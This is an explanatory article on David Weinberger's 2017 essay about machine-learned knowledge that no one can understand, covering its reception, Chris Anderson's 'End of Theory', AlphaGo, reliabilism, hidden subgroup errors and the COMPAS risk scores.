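# David Weinberger's 2017 essay "Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand"

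## What is the essay, and what was it responding to?

David Weinberger's 2017 essay "Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand" argues that machine learning gives people accurate conclusions whose grounds no human can follow. If so, people can know that something is true without anyone understanding why. Machine learning means fitting the numbers inside a program to data, so that the data determine how the program behaves, rather than rules that a person writes. The fitted program is called a machine learning model.

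Weinberger announced the essay on his blog on 19 April 2017 in a post titled *Alien knowledge*, which quotes part of the opening section. He wrote that people had thought knowing meant finding the order hidden in chaos and simplifying the world, but "It looks like we were wrong." The passage ends with "Knowing the world may require giving up on understanding it," which is more cautious than the "never" in the essay's title.

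### Publication, author and first readers

The essay has two titles and is cited as published by either Medium or Wired. Weinberger headed his announcement "Alien knowledge" and credited Medium, a platform for blogs and online magazines. The essay appeared in Backchannel, a technology magazine on Medium that had belonged to the Wired Media Group since June 2016, as Adweek reported. When it joined the group, Steven Levy of Backchannel said that it would keep publishing on Medium "as a client", in a statement excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2016). A year later, two months after the essay came out, the magazine moved to wired.com. *Backchannel Is Moving to Wired* (2017) reproduces the explanation of Backchannel's Jessi Hempel, who said that Medium had changed its business strategy and no longer concentrated on helping such publications make a profit. Later references therefore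 cite the essay as a Wired article. The longer title predates the move, since Josh Clark used it as the title of a short note on the essay, *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand* (2017), on 22 April 2017.

Weinberger writes about technology and has a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Toronto. He became a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, in 2004, and is still an affiliate there. He co-wrote *The Cluetrain Manifesto*, a 2000 best-seller about the social nature of the internet. His book *Too Big to Know* (2012) is about what happens to knowledge once it is on a network. The same month it came out, *The Atlantic* published his article on science and big data, "To Know but Not Understand", so he was writing about the gap between knowing and understanding five years before the essay. According to the Berkman Klein Center,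 he has focused on the philosophical implications of AI since 2016, and he spent four years as a writer-in-residence with Google's Responsible AI groups.

The account given here works from passages of the essay that other writers quoted and from Weinberger's announcement and other writings.

On the morning of the announcement, a user of MetaFilter, a community discussion site, posted a link to the essay (00dimitri00 (2017), in *Alien Knowledge*), and the thread had 27 comments by the evening. One commenter thought that the essay hid a good point "under a lot of breathy nonsense"; others worried about bias that nobody would notice, or doubted that the models would stay unreadable. Clark called the argument "super-intriguing" and asked where the stakes are so high that people should refuse to trust a machine's conclusion, however confident they are in the algorithm. In KMWorld's *Deep learning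 and ignorance*, Weinberger quotes a tweet from the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, "neither do I know how I catch a ball," which was a reply to one of Weinberger's articles on how inscrutable deep learning is.

By 2019, the essay was being used in teaching and cited in research. H2O's *Internet & Society* (2019), a reader for a spring course that year, lists it with two questions for students. The first is what dangers follow when people cannot read the form in which an algorithm stores its "knowledge". The second reverses Clark's question and is about whether an uninterpretable algorithm with good results would be acceptable in some settings. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) quoted the essay at length in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* to support a much stronger thesis, that advanced AI systems will make some decisions for which no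 explanation can be both accurate and comprehensible.

### Chris Anderson and "The End of Theory"

The summary at the top of the MetaFilter thread also included the sentence "Correlation supersedes causation, and science can advance even without coherent models", which one commenter disputed as though it were the essay's own scenario. The sentence comes from a 2008 essay by Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of Wired. *Big data, bigger dilemmas* (2015), a critical review of the debate over data-intensive science, credits it to that essay, and *Kolmogorov complexity as a hidden factor of scientific discourse* (2013) quotes it almost word for word from the same piece. Two people in the thread noticed the resemblance, and one asked whether this had been a Wired editorial some years before.

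Anderson's cover story, "The End of Theory: The Data Deluge Makes the Scientific Method Obsolete", appeared in the summer of 2008. *The End of Theory?* (2008), a critical reply from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, includes an extract with the main steps of his argument. Scientists form a model of how something works, derive a testable hypothesis and run an experiment. Because a correlation (two things that rise and fall together) may be a coincidence, they want to know the mechanism that connects the two before they draw a conclusion. Anderson held that with enough data this routine of "hypothesize, model, test" was becoming obsolete, because a computer could search for patterns with no hypothesis about what it would find.

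Anderson explained his idea in *Search and Destroy*, a WNYC Studios radio interview with Brooke Gladstone. Google's search engine ranked a web page by looking at which other pages linked to it. It could handle the whole web because it did not analyze what each page was about or why anyone had linked to it. Anderson saw the same method in the work of the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced the genetic material in samples of sea water and air. An unfamiliar sequence counted as a new species, even though nobody knew what the organism looked like or how it lived.

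In that interview Anderson also took back part of the headline, saying that magazine editors "sometimes pump up our headlines" and asking to delete the word "obsolete". He still claimed that data analysis is a new instrument, comparable to the microscope, and that for many purposes "correlation is enough", though causes and theories would follow some day.

Princeton CITP raised an objection that still applies after the retreat. It granted that enough data can rule out coincidence, but said the main problem is that the same correlation can have different causes. Suppose that people who eat spinach have stronger muscles. Spinach may build muscle. Or people in poor health, whose muscles are weaker, may dislike spinach, and it may even be bad for them, in which case advising everyone to eat more of it would do harm. Or some syndrome may cause both the weakness and the dislike. All three explanations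 fit the correlation, but each would justify different advice. More data of the same kind won't show which is true, while an experiment can. The objection is sound against anyone who wants to change one of the correlated things in order to affect the other. It has less force against someone who only wants to predict, since spinach-eaters will be the stronger group under any of the three explanations, at least as long as nobody intervenes.

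The method spread anyway. *Causality and exposome*, a recent article on research into the environmental exposures that affect health, reports that searches without a prior hypothesis have become widespread in that field. It also criticizes the field's machine learning as a "black box" in which the role of any single variable is very hard to determine.

Weinberger's position resembles Anderson's, but they disagree about models. Anderson proposed doing without them, while Weinberger says that the machines have models that are too big for people to understand. In a passage that Clark quotes, Weinberger writes that we can now "let our computers make models as big as they need to", whereas earlier science had to reduce phenomena until a fairly simple model fitted. Anderson told Gladstone that Google's approach might let people "act in the absence of knowledge". Weinberger calls what the machines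 produce knowledge, which turns a dispute about scientific method into one about what knowledge is.

### A network small enough to read

The models that worried Weinberger are mainly neural networks. A neural network is a machine learning model made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit's signal affects the next. In the simplest version, each unit multiplies every incoming signal by its weight, adds the results, and "fires" (sends a 1 instead of a 0) if the total exceeds a threshold. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers.

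A very small network shows what it would mean to understand one. The example is this reference's own and does not come from the essay. There are two inputs, x and y, and each is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The first unit fires if x + y exceeds 0.5. The second fires if x + y exceeds 1.5. The output unit takes the first unit's signal, subtracts the second's, and fires if the difference exceeds 0.5. Only four cases are possible:

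| x | y | x + y | First unit | Second unit | First minus second | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network detects when exactly one input is on. In ordinary words, the first unit means "at least one input is on", the second means "both are on", and the output means "at least one, and not both". Anyone who knows these descriptions knows why the network answers as it does and can predict its answers.

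Nine numbers define this network: six weights (five are 1, and one is −1 for the subtraction) and three thresholds. A person picked these numbers, but in machine learning a training procedure sets them. It usually starts with random values, compares the network's output with the right answer on one example after another, and shifts each number a little to reduce the error. Networks in practical use have units with graded signals, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the error. Because the procedure adjusts the numbers only to make the answers more accurate, it does not favour units that a person could name.

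Even in a network this small, correct answers do not determine what each unit represents. Suppose that the first unit instead fires if x − y exceeds 0.5, the second if y − x exceeds 0.5, and the output if the sum of their signals exceeds 0.5. The four answers are the same as before, but the first unit now represents "only x is on" and the second "only y is on". Someone who sees just the inputs and outputs cannot tell which of the two networks produced them. According to a survey that Yampolskiy quotes, large models have the same problem. Training on the same data can produce several accurate models with different internal pathways, so an explanation that is right for one may be wrong for another.

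The rest of the difficulty comes from size. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and the number of possible pictures is 2 to the power 784, which has 237 digits, so nobody can write out the table. A unit that adds up hundreds of signals, each with its own weight, may respond to a mixture that no language has a word for, and its effect on the output depends on thousands of other units that are just as hard to name. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, the essay similarly says that the influences among the variables are too specific to each case for people to draw any general rule from them.

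Yampolskiy illustrates the consequence with a bank that uses a network to decide on mortgages from a hundred facts about each applicant. If the bank explains a refusal by the one or two facts that weighed most, it leaves out about 98 others that contributed, and without those the decision might have gone the other way. If it gives the applicant all the facts and weights, it is providing a copy of the model rather than an explanation.

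This condition is called opacity, meaning that people cannot follow how a model gets from input to output. It differs from secrecy because the engineers who own a network can print out every weight and check every multiplication and still be unable to explain why it gave one answer rather than another.

### Why a right answer may fall short of knowledge

Opacity is more than a practical nuisance if knowledge requires more than being right, as philosophers have traditionally held. The traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief, which means that a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she has good reasons for believing it. Suppose two people correctly believe that a jar holds 412 beans, one because she counted them and the other because he named the first number that came to mind. Only the first person knows how many beans there are, because the second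 has no good reason for his belief.

The essay traces this idea to Plato, in a passage that Clark quotes, and describes it as the standard view for over two thousand years. An opaque model's predictions fit this view badly. Suppose a network with a long record of accuracy predicts that a patient will fall ill within the year, her doctor believes it, and she does fall ill. The doctor's belief was true, and the network is right far too often for it to have been a lucky guess. Yet neither the doctor nor the engineers who trained the network can say what about this patient pointed to the illness. Any grounds for the belief lie in the network's weights, and Weinberger's argument about justification starts from there.

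## How does the essay separate knowledge from understanding?

Weinberger separates knowledge from understanding by moving justification from the human mind to the machine. Understanding means grasping why or how something is so, not just knowing that it is, and it can't be moved there in the same way. On this view, the doctor knew that her patient would fall ill but did not understand why.

Yampolskiy quotes the main passages. Put in order, they give an argument with six steps:

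1. Some models that machines learn from data predict better than models that people write.
2. People rely on the output of these models as knowledge.
3. Knowledge includes the justification of a belief.
4. The justification for these predictions lies in the model.
5. No human mind can comprehend the model.
6. So knowledge cannot be purely a class of mental content, meaning something that exists wholly in people's minds.

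### What the steps assume

The claim about prediction is the safest, since Weinberger needs only some cases in which a learned model does better. Treating the output as knowledge is riskier, because people often act on things they would not claim to know, as when someone takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain. Weinberger adds the condition "if we choose to use it", which makes counting the output as knowledge partly a decision. A critic who regards a network's predictions only as good bets can accept the other premises and still reject the conclusion.

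It is also debatable whether the justification lies in the model. The network's grounds for predicting this patient's illness are in its weights, but the doctor's grounds for believing the network may be its past accuracy, which she can state and check. If that record is enough to justify her belief, she has the justification in her own mind. (Reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually gives true beliefs, starts from a similar thought.)

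Weinberger seems to require more than a record of correct predictions. In his July 2017 column *The future of predictability*, he holds that someone who cannot say why the future will turn out one way is only guessing, as with a throw of the dice. But he also accepts there that machines can make predictions no human brain could explain. The two positions are consistent if the model supplies the reasons that the person lacks.

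The word "includes" also matters, because the conclusion follows only if the justification is part of the knowledge. Driving legally requires a licence, but the licence is not part of the driving. Similarly, knowing something might require that a justification exist somewhere, while the knowledge itself remains a belief in someone's mind. The traditional account already had one ingredient outside the mind, truth, since whether the jar holds 412 beans depends on the jar. Placing the reasons outside the mind as well would be new.

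The claim that no mind *can* comprehend the model is stronger than the argument requires. If nobody actually comprehends it, the justification is already outside every mind, and the stronger claim adds only that it will stay there. The argument therefore depends mostly on calling the predictions knowledge and on placing their justification in the model.

In a passage Clark quotes, Weinberger calls the task of justification "not just difficult or daunting but impossible". This differs from saying that a machine holds the justification. If no justification exists, then by Plato's standard there is no knowledge to explain. If it exists in a form that people cannot follow, a person and a machine might meet the standard together. The second possibility fits the essay better, because Weinberger also writes that people know what they know only by being "deeply in league with alien tools".

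### What "alien" means

Weinberger compares trusting an opaque network with trusting a string theorist. A layperson can't follow the theorist, whose field is a highly mathematical theory of what matter is made of. But other physicists can follow the theorist and catch mistakes, and the layperson could join them after years of study. A layperson who trusts the theorist is therefore relying on a community in which somebody understands the reasons. An opaque network has no such community behind it, since its engineers can't explain its prediction any better than a doctor who uses it can. Weinberger concludes that the network's justification differs in kind from human justification.

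*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on research that tries to explain what models compute, defines "alien" more narrowly. A machine may use concepts that its human interpreter lacks but could learn with effort or a good explanation. The paper calls a concept alien only if it cannot be effectively translated into human terms. Weinberger's evidence, that people cannot follow these models, doesn't show whether the models' concepts are untranslatable or only unfamiliar.

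Weinberger insists that "'alien' doesn't mean 'wrong'", and suggests that machines may be closer than people to the truth about how things are. The first point is sound, but the second does not follow from accurate predictions, as an example on Weinberger's own blog shows. Joho the Blog's *Predicting the tides based on purposefully false models* (2017), posted less than three weeks after the essay, describes the method behind the mechanical tide-predicting machines of the nineteenth century. Tides depend on irregular coasts and depths as well as on the sun and moon. Lord Kelvin postulated extra, fictitious suns and moons moving in perfect circles, and shifted them or added more until the results matched the recorded tides. The predictions were good even though these bodies did not exist, and a later American machine could predict the tide at any hour. Weinberger notes that such a model cannot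 be used to find the real causes of the tide, and sees "a very rough analogy" with some machine learning.

A false model can also fail without warning when conditions change. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread who builds models of how people choose to travel gave the example of a trip's time and cost, which both rise with distance. The formula that best fits the data may therefore exaggerate how much people dislike spending time and offset this by implying that they *like* spending money. It works until someone uses it to predict the effects of a proposed toll road. A modeller can see that the sign on the cost is wrong in a short formula, but the same mistake could go unnoticed in a large network.

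### Three claims in one

The essay runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- People cannot now follow these models.
- People never could follow them.
- The world itself is too intricate for simple laws to make it understandable.

The "never" in the title is a claim about the limits of human minds. People's failure to follow large networks up to 2017 cannot establish that claim, because new research could make the networks possible to follow. A MetaFilter commenter called kitten_hat made this objection and added that networks are "varying shades of grey" rather than black boxes.

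Weinberger's claim about the world, as distinct from models, is that even if the rules are simple and elegant, the things they govern affect one another in so many ways that human brains cannot begin to comprehend them. An earlier column in KMWorld (2015) used the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, to illustrate this kind of complexity. Each square on a grid turns black or white according to the colours of its eight neighbours. The rules take a minute to learn, but in general the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to apply them again and again. A patient person can check every step on paper, so people can follow everything a system does and still have no formula that predicts it.

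Weinberger put the claim most clearly in a later essay, Aeon's *Our world is a black box*, which says that particulars would overwhelm the explanatory power of the rules "even if we knew all the rules". In one of its examples, a falling coin, the laws of gravity and air resistance give the time of the fall, but a complete calculation would have to include the air stirred up by passing pigeons and the pull of distant stars. Weinberger grants that the simple calculation is usually good enough. Someone who knows the laws also seems to understand why the coin falls as it does, even if she can't calculate the exact time. So the coin shows a limit on exact prediction, but it shows a limit on understanding only if understanding requires every detail. The essay's other example, a pile-up on a highway, is stronger, because small details determine whether a car escapes with a bent fender or explodes,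 and the laws of motion alone don't explain the difference.

Weinberger also treats the models' success as evidence that the world is complex. If a model works and nobody can explain it, it may have captured something true that is too complex to explain. Weinberger (2023), in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, concedes that this is only sometimes so, since a thing may be inexplicable just because nobody has found the explanation yet. The complexity can also come from the model. For example, someone could train a network with thousands of units to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Its weights might be unreadable, although the pattern takes one short sentence to state and three units to compute.

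### AlphaGo

One of the essay's examples is AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250 to the power 150 possible sequences, a number with 360 digits. No computer can check them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo explored a tiny fraction of them.

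Two neural networks guided the search. The policy network gave each legal move a probability. Its designers trained it on about 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time in games outside its training data. They then improved a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself. Games between copies of this stronger network supplied the training data for the value network, which estimated who would win from a given position.

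To choose a move, AlphaGo ran many simulations, each in four stages:

1. Starting from the current position, it moved down the tree, always picking the move with the best average result so far plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. For P = 0.4, the fraction falls from 0.4 to 0.1 after three visits, so the search gradually turns to moves it has tried less.
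2. At the edge of the tree, the policy network gave probabilities to the possible next moves.
3. AlphaGo scored the position it had reached in two ways, on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). One score came from the value network. The other was the result of a quick game played to the end by a faster and cruder move-picker. AlphaGo averaged them, so an estimate of 0.6 and a win gave 0.8.
4. It added this score to the running average of every move on the path.

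After the last simulation, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most often.

In the MetaFilter thread, the commenter ethansr objected that the essay makes AlphaGo sound like a fairly straightforward application of deep learning, when even the paper's title mentions tree search. The ratings that Silver and colleagues report support the objection. AlphaGo on a single machine rated 2890, while the policy network without search rated 1517 and the search without either neural network rated 1457. On their scale, a 230-point lead means winning 79% of games. By the scale's formula, the full program would lose about one game in 2,700 to the policy network alone.

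People can inspect part of AlphaGo's justification for a move by looking at its search tree, which shows the replies it considered and how each line of play scored. Human players justify moves in much the same way, by saying what would happen next. But the value network's reasons for scoring one position higher than another are opaque.

The designers also built more human knowledge into the 2016 program than Weinberger's later Aeon essay suggests. Its networks received information about captures and legal moves computed from the rules, and its search used the rules to generate moves and score finished games. The Aeon essay describes training a system to play Go from boards and moves "without even telling it the rules", which isn't true of this program.

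### The Mississippi River Basin Model

Two commenters in the thread noted that the essay also links to a much older kind of model. The Mississippi River Basin Model was a working concrete miniature of the river system, built near Jackson, Mississippi. In *Modeling nature*, on Joho the Blog, Weinberger recommended Kristi Dykema Cheramie's history of it, *The Scale of Nature*, published in Places Journal. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *Mississippi River Basin Model*, the model covered 200 acres and represented 41% of the land area of the United States. Its scale was 1:2000 horizontally and 1:100 vertically. Cheramie reports that the model simulated a day on the river in about five minutes.

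Fatherree's (2004) official history of the laboratory that ran the model, *The First 75 Years*, explains how engineers matched the model to the real river. They roughened the channels with scored concrete, ridges and small blocks, and used folded wire screen for trees. Then they ran a scaled-down version of the largest flood on record and adjusted the roughness until the water levels matched. In April 1952, as a record flood came down the Missouri, they ran the Missouri section of the model day and night. The tests showed that the levees at Omaha and Council Bluffs were too low. Crews raised them, and the added height held back the flood. A former project engineer interviewed in 99% Invisible's *America's Last Top Model* remembered the predicted water levels as correct to within two-tenths of a foot.

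The presenters of that programme point out that a physical model "doesn't require equations at all", because the flowing water produces the result. Stanford Gibson, an engineer with the Army Corps, told them that equations still could not represent some river processes. Adjusting the model's roughness until it reproduces a past flood also resembles training a network. But each part of the river model stood for something an engineer could name, such as a levee or a wood, and anyone could watch where the water spilled over. Cheramie says engineers learned from the model to see the river and its tributaries as one connected system. People can therefore predict without equations and gain understanding by doing so, which makes the model a poor parallel for an opaque network.

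### "Foreswearing" knowledge

Weinberger considers keeping knowledge as it has been since Plato by no longer relying on models that people cannot understand, even accurate ones. In the passage that Clark quotes, he calls this "foreswearing some types of knowledge" and says that societies already do it when the harm to society would be too great. Courts exclude some evidence because admitting it would encourage the police to gather evidence illegally. Review boards at research institutions can stop a worthwhile study if it might harm participants. The law forbids credit agencies to use some predictions, such as those linking race or religion to creditworthiness, even if the data support them.

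These precedents show that a society can reasonably give up accurate information. But courts, review boards and credit laws restrict information because of how people get it or what they do with it, not merely because nobody understands how it was derived. Rejecting information because it is opaque therefore needs a separate argument.

The best comment in the MetaFilter thread, by leotrotsky, is about hidden errors. He or she imagined a diagnostic network that does at least as well as a doctor overall but consistently prescribes the wrong treatment for one group of patients. If that group is 2% of the population, the network can fail everyone in it and still be right 98% of the time. The overall accuracy would not reveal the fault, but people who could read the model might notice it before it hurt anyone.

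kitten_hat liked the idea of foreswearing because it addresses how people should behave without first settling what counts as knowledge. The commenter proposed matching the required degree of understanding to the use, with criteria for how "grey" a model may be in credit scoring, criminal justice or medicine. A model that is too obscure for sentencing could then be acceptable for a task where mistakes do little harm. Another commenter, Diablevert, doubted that a mathematical analysis would be enough for this unless someone could put the result into words that show cause and effect. Diablevert also thought that credit companies would rather not look inside their models, since finding discrimination there could increase their legal liability.

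## Can a prediction that nobody can explain count as knowledge?

People know how to do many things they can't explain, as Tim O'Reilly pointed out in a tweet about catching a ball. Perhaps a network's prediction can likewise count as knowledge even if nobody can explain it.

Weinberger answered in KMWorld that catching a ball is know-how, like playing a Chopin polonaise, and know-how never had to be transparent. Someone else had replied to O'Reilly with a rule that explains the catch, "keep the ball in the centre of your visual field", but Weinberger notes that people could catch balls before they read it. His own articles are about knowledge that people state and build up together, such as that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* in 1599. Weinberger can't remember which book he got that date from, and when he looked it up online, he didn't trace the web page's source. He thinks this is as it should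 be, because nobody would make progress if everyone had to repeat the original research. But if the date mattered enough, someone could follow the sources back. With deep learning this can be impossible, because the network is too big for anyone to trace.

Shared statements often come from know-how, which is a problem for this answer. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) retells an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman in which an expert and a novice bird-watcher both correctly believe that a bird on a branch is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert recognizes the bird but can't describe the mental process involved. The expert's statement can still go into a survey that other people rely on. They can check it by asking a second expert or taking a photograph, without reconstructing the first expert's thinking.

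Weinberger accepts this kind of check. He counts AlphaGo's victories as proof that deep learning works for Go, and better forecasts as proof that it works for the weather. He has doubts about uses such as hiring, where nobody is sure that the output is right. An employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done, so the results can't show whether the output was right. But a manager who hires by instinct has the same problem. Weinberger's examples therefore support the claim that opacity matters most where people cannot check the answers independently, which is narrower than the conclusion he argues for.

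Science has gone beyond intuition before. Newton's law of gravity predicted the orbits of the planets, though Newton could not explain how one body pulls on another across empty space. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to work through cases that would have been nearly impossible to check by hand. These precedents only partly support O'Reilly, because people understood how the results followed from the law or the program, and they cannot understand how a large network's results follow from the network.

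### Hornstein on prediction and explanation

The linguist Norbert Hornstein criticized the essay in *Explanation, prediction and control*, published on Faculty of Language in September 2017. He accepts that correlations are often enough for control, meaning getting a result that people want. There was plenty of evidence that aspirin relieved headaches before anyone knew how it worked. But he thinks the aim of science is to explain how things happen. He imagines a program that rates the acceptability of sentences exactly as a native speaker would, although nobody can interpret its workings. It might improve telephone menus, but he argues that it would have no scientific value, because native speakers already do this perfectly. Linguists know that people can judge sentences and want to know how they do it.

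The example works because the program only copies an ability that people already have. In the MetaFilter thread, mark k similarly argued that a network that learns to recognize a handwritten 8 may reach human level but has discovered nothing. A network that predicts which patients will fall ill is different because it supplies information that nobody had. Hornstein's distinction still holds, since the network doesn't explain the illness, but its predictions could be valuable to medical researchers.

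A commenter under the Faculty of Language post pointed out that even a network that only copies people can be useful to science as a counterexample. Suppose that, according to a theory, nothing can learn a certain pattern of grammar without some built-in rule. If a network without the rule learns the pattern, the theory is wrong, whether or not anyone can interpret its weights.

Hornstein also attacks a claim that is Chris Anderson's, not Weinberger's. He quotes as the essay's "main thesis" a passage saying that correlation supersedes causation and that data offer "a whole new way of understanding the world". Gawker's *Wired editor Chris Anderson's latest book proposal would throw scientific method under a bus* quotes the same passage in an attack on Anderson. Hornstein infers from it that Weinberger wants to redefine understanding to include a good enough correlation. But Weinberger himself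 writes that knowing the world may require giving up on understanding it, which distinguishes knowing from understanding. Hornstein quotes this sentence too, and dismisses the "may" as a weasel word.

He also calls the new methods atheoretical, a label that fits Anderson's description of them better than Weinberger's. Andrews (2025) rejects the label, arguing that machine learning needs concepts or theory before it can infer anything from data.

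Hornstein's point about simplification still stands after the correction. Weinberger says scientists simplified the world because their minds and tools could not handle anything bigger. Hornstein replies that a good simplification exposes the mechanism. Gravity works the same way between lumps of any shape, but its strength is much easier to determine from two perfect spheres. A model fitted to thousands of irregular lumps would cover more data but reveal less about gravity. This argument is convincing where there is a simple underlying mechanism, but less so for Weinberger's highway pile-up, where the outcome depends on small details.

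Hornstein adds that understanding has practical uses, because knowing how aspirin works let chemists develop different pain relievers. His example, ibuprofen, is wrong, because it was on sale in Britain in 1969, two years before John Vane published aspirin's mechanism. Celecoxib is a better example, because chemists designed it to spare the stomach by blocking mainly one of the two enzymes that aspirin blocks. Hornstein was also wrong to predict that deep learning would "crash" even as technology.

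### The track record as justification

Weinberger could grant that prediction is not explanation and still call the prediction knowledge. Whether he would be right depends on what justifies a belief. According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Grounds for trust* (2019), by Durán and Formanek, uses the example of an espresso machine to show why reliability is valuable. A good cup from a reliable machine may taste no better than one a bad machine makes by luck, but the owner of the reliable machine can expect another good cup tomorrow.

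On this view, Weinberger is wrong to place the justification inside the model, because the doctor can rely on the network's track record. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) therefore concludes that people can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding its inner workings.

Strictly speaking, reliability justifies the belief, and the track record is only evidence of that reliability. Smart and colleagues note that a person can know things by eyesight without being able to prove that eyesight is reliable. So a reliabilist can accept Weinberger's conclusion that knowledge is not purely in people's minds, but will add that this was already true of eyesight and is not specific to machines.

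A track record can be strong evidence. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, explains the standard method of testing a model on cases left out of its training. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading such a test is likely to be. The probability that the success rate on N randomly drawn cases differs from the true accuracy by d or more is at most 2e^(−2Nd²). For 10,000 cases and a difference of two percentage points (d = 0.02), this is 2e^(−8), or about 1 in 1,500. If the model gets 9,500 of the 10,000 right, the testers can be confident, without examining its weights, that its accuracy is between 93% and 97%.

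A model's accuracy on test cases justifies relying on its later predictions only if nobody used those cases to choose the model, and if the later cases come from the same population. The second condition often fails. In an example from Smart and colleagues, dragonflies find water by the way it polarizes light. Oil polarizes light much more strongly, so they land on pools of oil and get stuck. Grote and colleagues describe a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It could do well on photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, then fail on a husky in snow. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) accordingly restricts the use of a model's outputs as evidence to the population on which the model has proved accurate.

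### What the total can hide

A model can also fail within that population. In this invented example, two models take the same test, and 500 of the 10,000 cases come from one group of patients:

| | Cases | Model A right | Model B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 500 | 300 (60%) | 475 (95%) |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 9,200 (96.8%) | 9,025 (95%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 (95%) | 9,500 (95%) |

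The models have the same error total, but Model A makes 200 of its 500 errors (40%) on the group, which is 5% of the patients. This is the harm that leotrotsky worried about in the MetaFilter thread.

The testers can find the fault without examining the model's inner workings if they know which group's cases to count separately, but they may not know. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient give 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a test of 10,000 cases leaves more than 99% of them untested. kitten_hat mentioned methods that "zoom in" on the kinds of examples a model gets wrong, but conceded that these methods need enough such examples in the test data.

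Another commenter, splitpeasoup, thought this was the essay's one good point. Bias gets into a model through the people who prepare its data, whether or not anyone can read the model, but it is harder to spot in a network. Diablevert imagined a network that offers credit cards only to households with incomes over $70,000 in mostly white neighbourhoods. Such a network might predict repayment well, and its accuracy would then not reveal the discrimination.

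The example also exposes a difficulty in reliabilism itself, because the reliability of Model A's prediction for one patient from the group depends on how the case is described. The model is right 95% of the time overall but 60% of the time for this group, and a narrower description of the patient would give yet another figure. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised it as an objection to reliabilism in 1998. Grote and colleagues report Stefan Buijsman's proposal to measure reliability over cases similar to the one in question. That seems right, but deciding which cases are similar for this model is hard without some idea of what the model responds to, so opacity matters even to a reliabilist.

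The question matters in practice when a doctor disagrees with a model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) explains that reliabilism seems to imply that the doctor should defer to the model if it is more reliable than she is. Suppose she is right about 90% of patients in every group, and Model A is right about 95% of patients overall but only 60% in one group. If she always defers to Model A, she becomes more accurate overall but much less accurate for that group.

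### Asking for more than accuracy

Some reliabilists therefore want more than a good score. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a ranking measure, which means that, given one random photograph from each class, it would rate the criminal's face as more criminal about 95% of the time. Durán treats this score as the share of faces the network classified correctly, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. They took this as a sign that the original result was more than an accident of the training.

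Durán concludes that nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal on the basis of the network's output. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was given only faces. Finding out which facial features it used would not help, because this would only describe how it produced the output. Durán wants support from technical testing, a connection with established science and expert knowledge, and scrutiny by other people, such as attempts to replicate the result.

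This partly answers Weinberger's point about the string theorist, because a community can give reasons for trusting the network even if nobody can give the reasons for a particular output. But requiring a connection with established science favours predictions that people already partly understand. An accurate prediction that no theory gave anyone reason to expect would do badly by this standard, and Weinberger calls that sort of knowledge alien. Grote and colleagues raise a related worry that the approach relies on a field's settled standards for using a model, which the arrival of machine learning unsettles.

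Scientists can sometimes avoid the question. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity is irrelevant when researchers treat an output only as a lead and justify it by other means. In one of Durán's examples, a system called BenevolentAI helped researchers identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. A clinical trial can show whether the drug helps, regardless of how researchers found it. The doctor whose patient may fall ill within the year can't avoid the question this way, because she has to decide what to do before the outcome is known.

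### When the prediction is about a person

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing an output, and conclude that it is probably a mistake to demand an explanation before believing it. But they argue that acting on the output may also need a moral justification. A person affected by a serious decision must be able to contest it, and somebody must be accountable for it. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that influences decisions about release by scoring how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The prisoner can't offer the model extenuating circumstances. The score reflects how often people with similar records are rearrested, and does not explain why this prisoner would be. Smart and colleagues propose surrounding such models with a "moral wrapper" of human procedures through which people can challenge the result.

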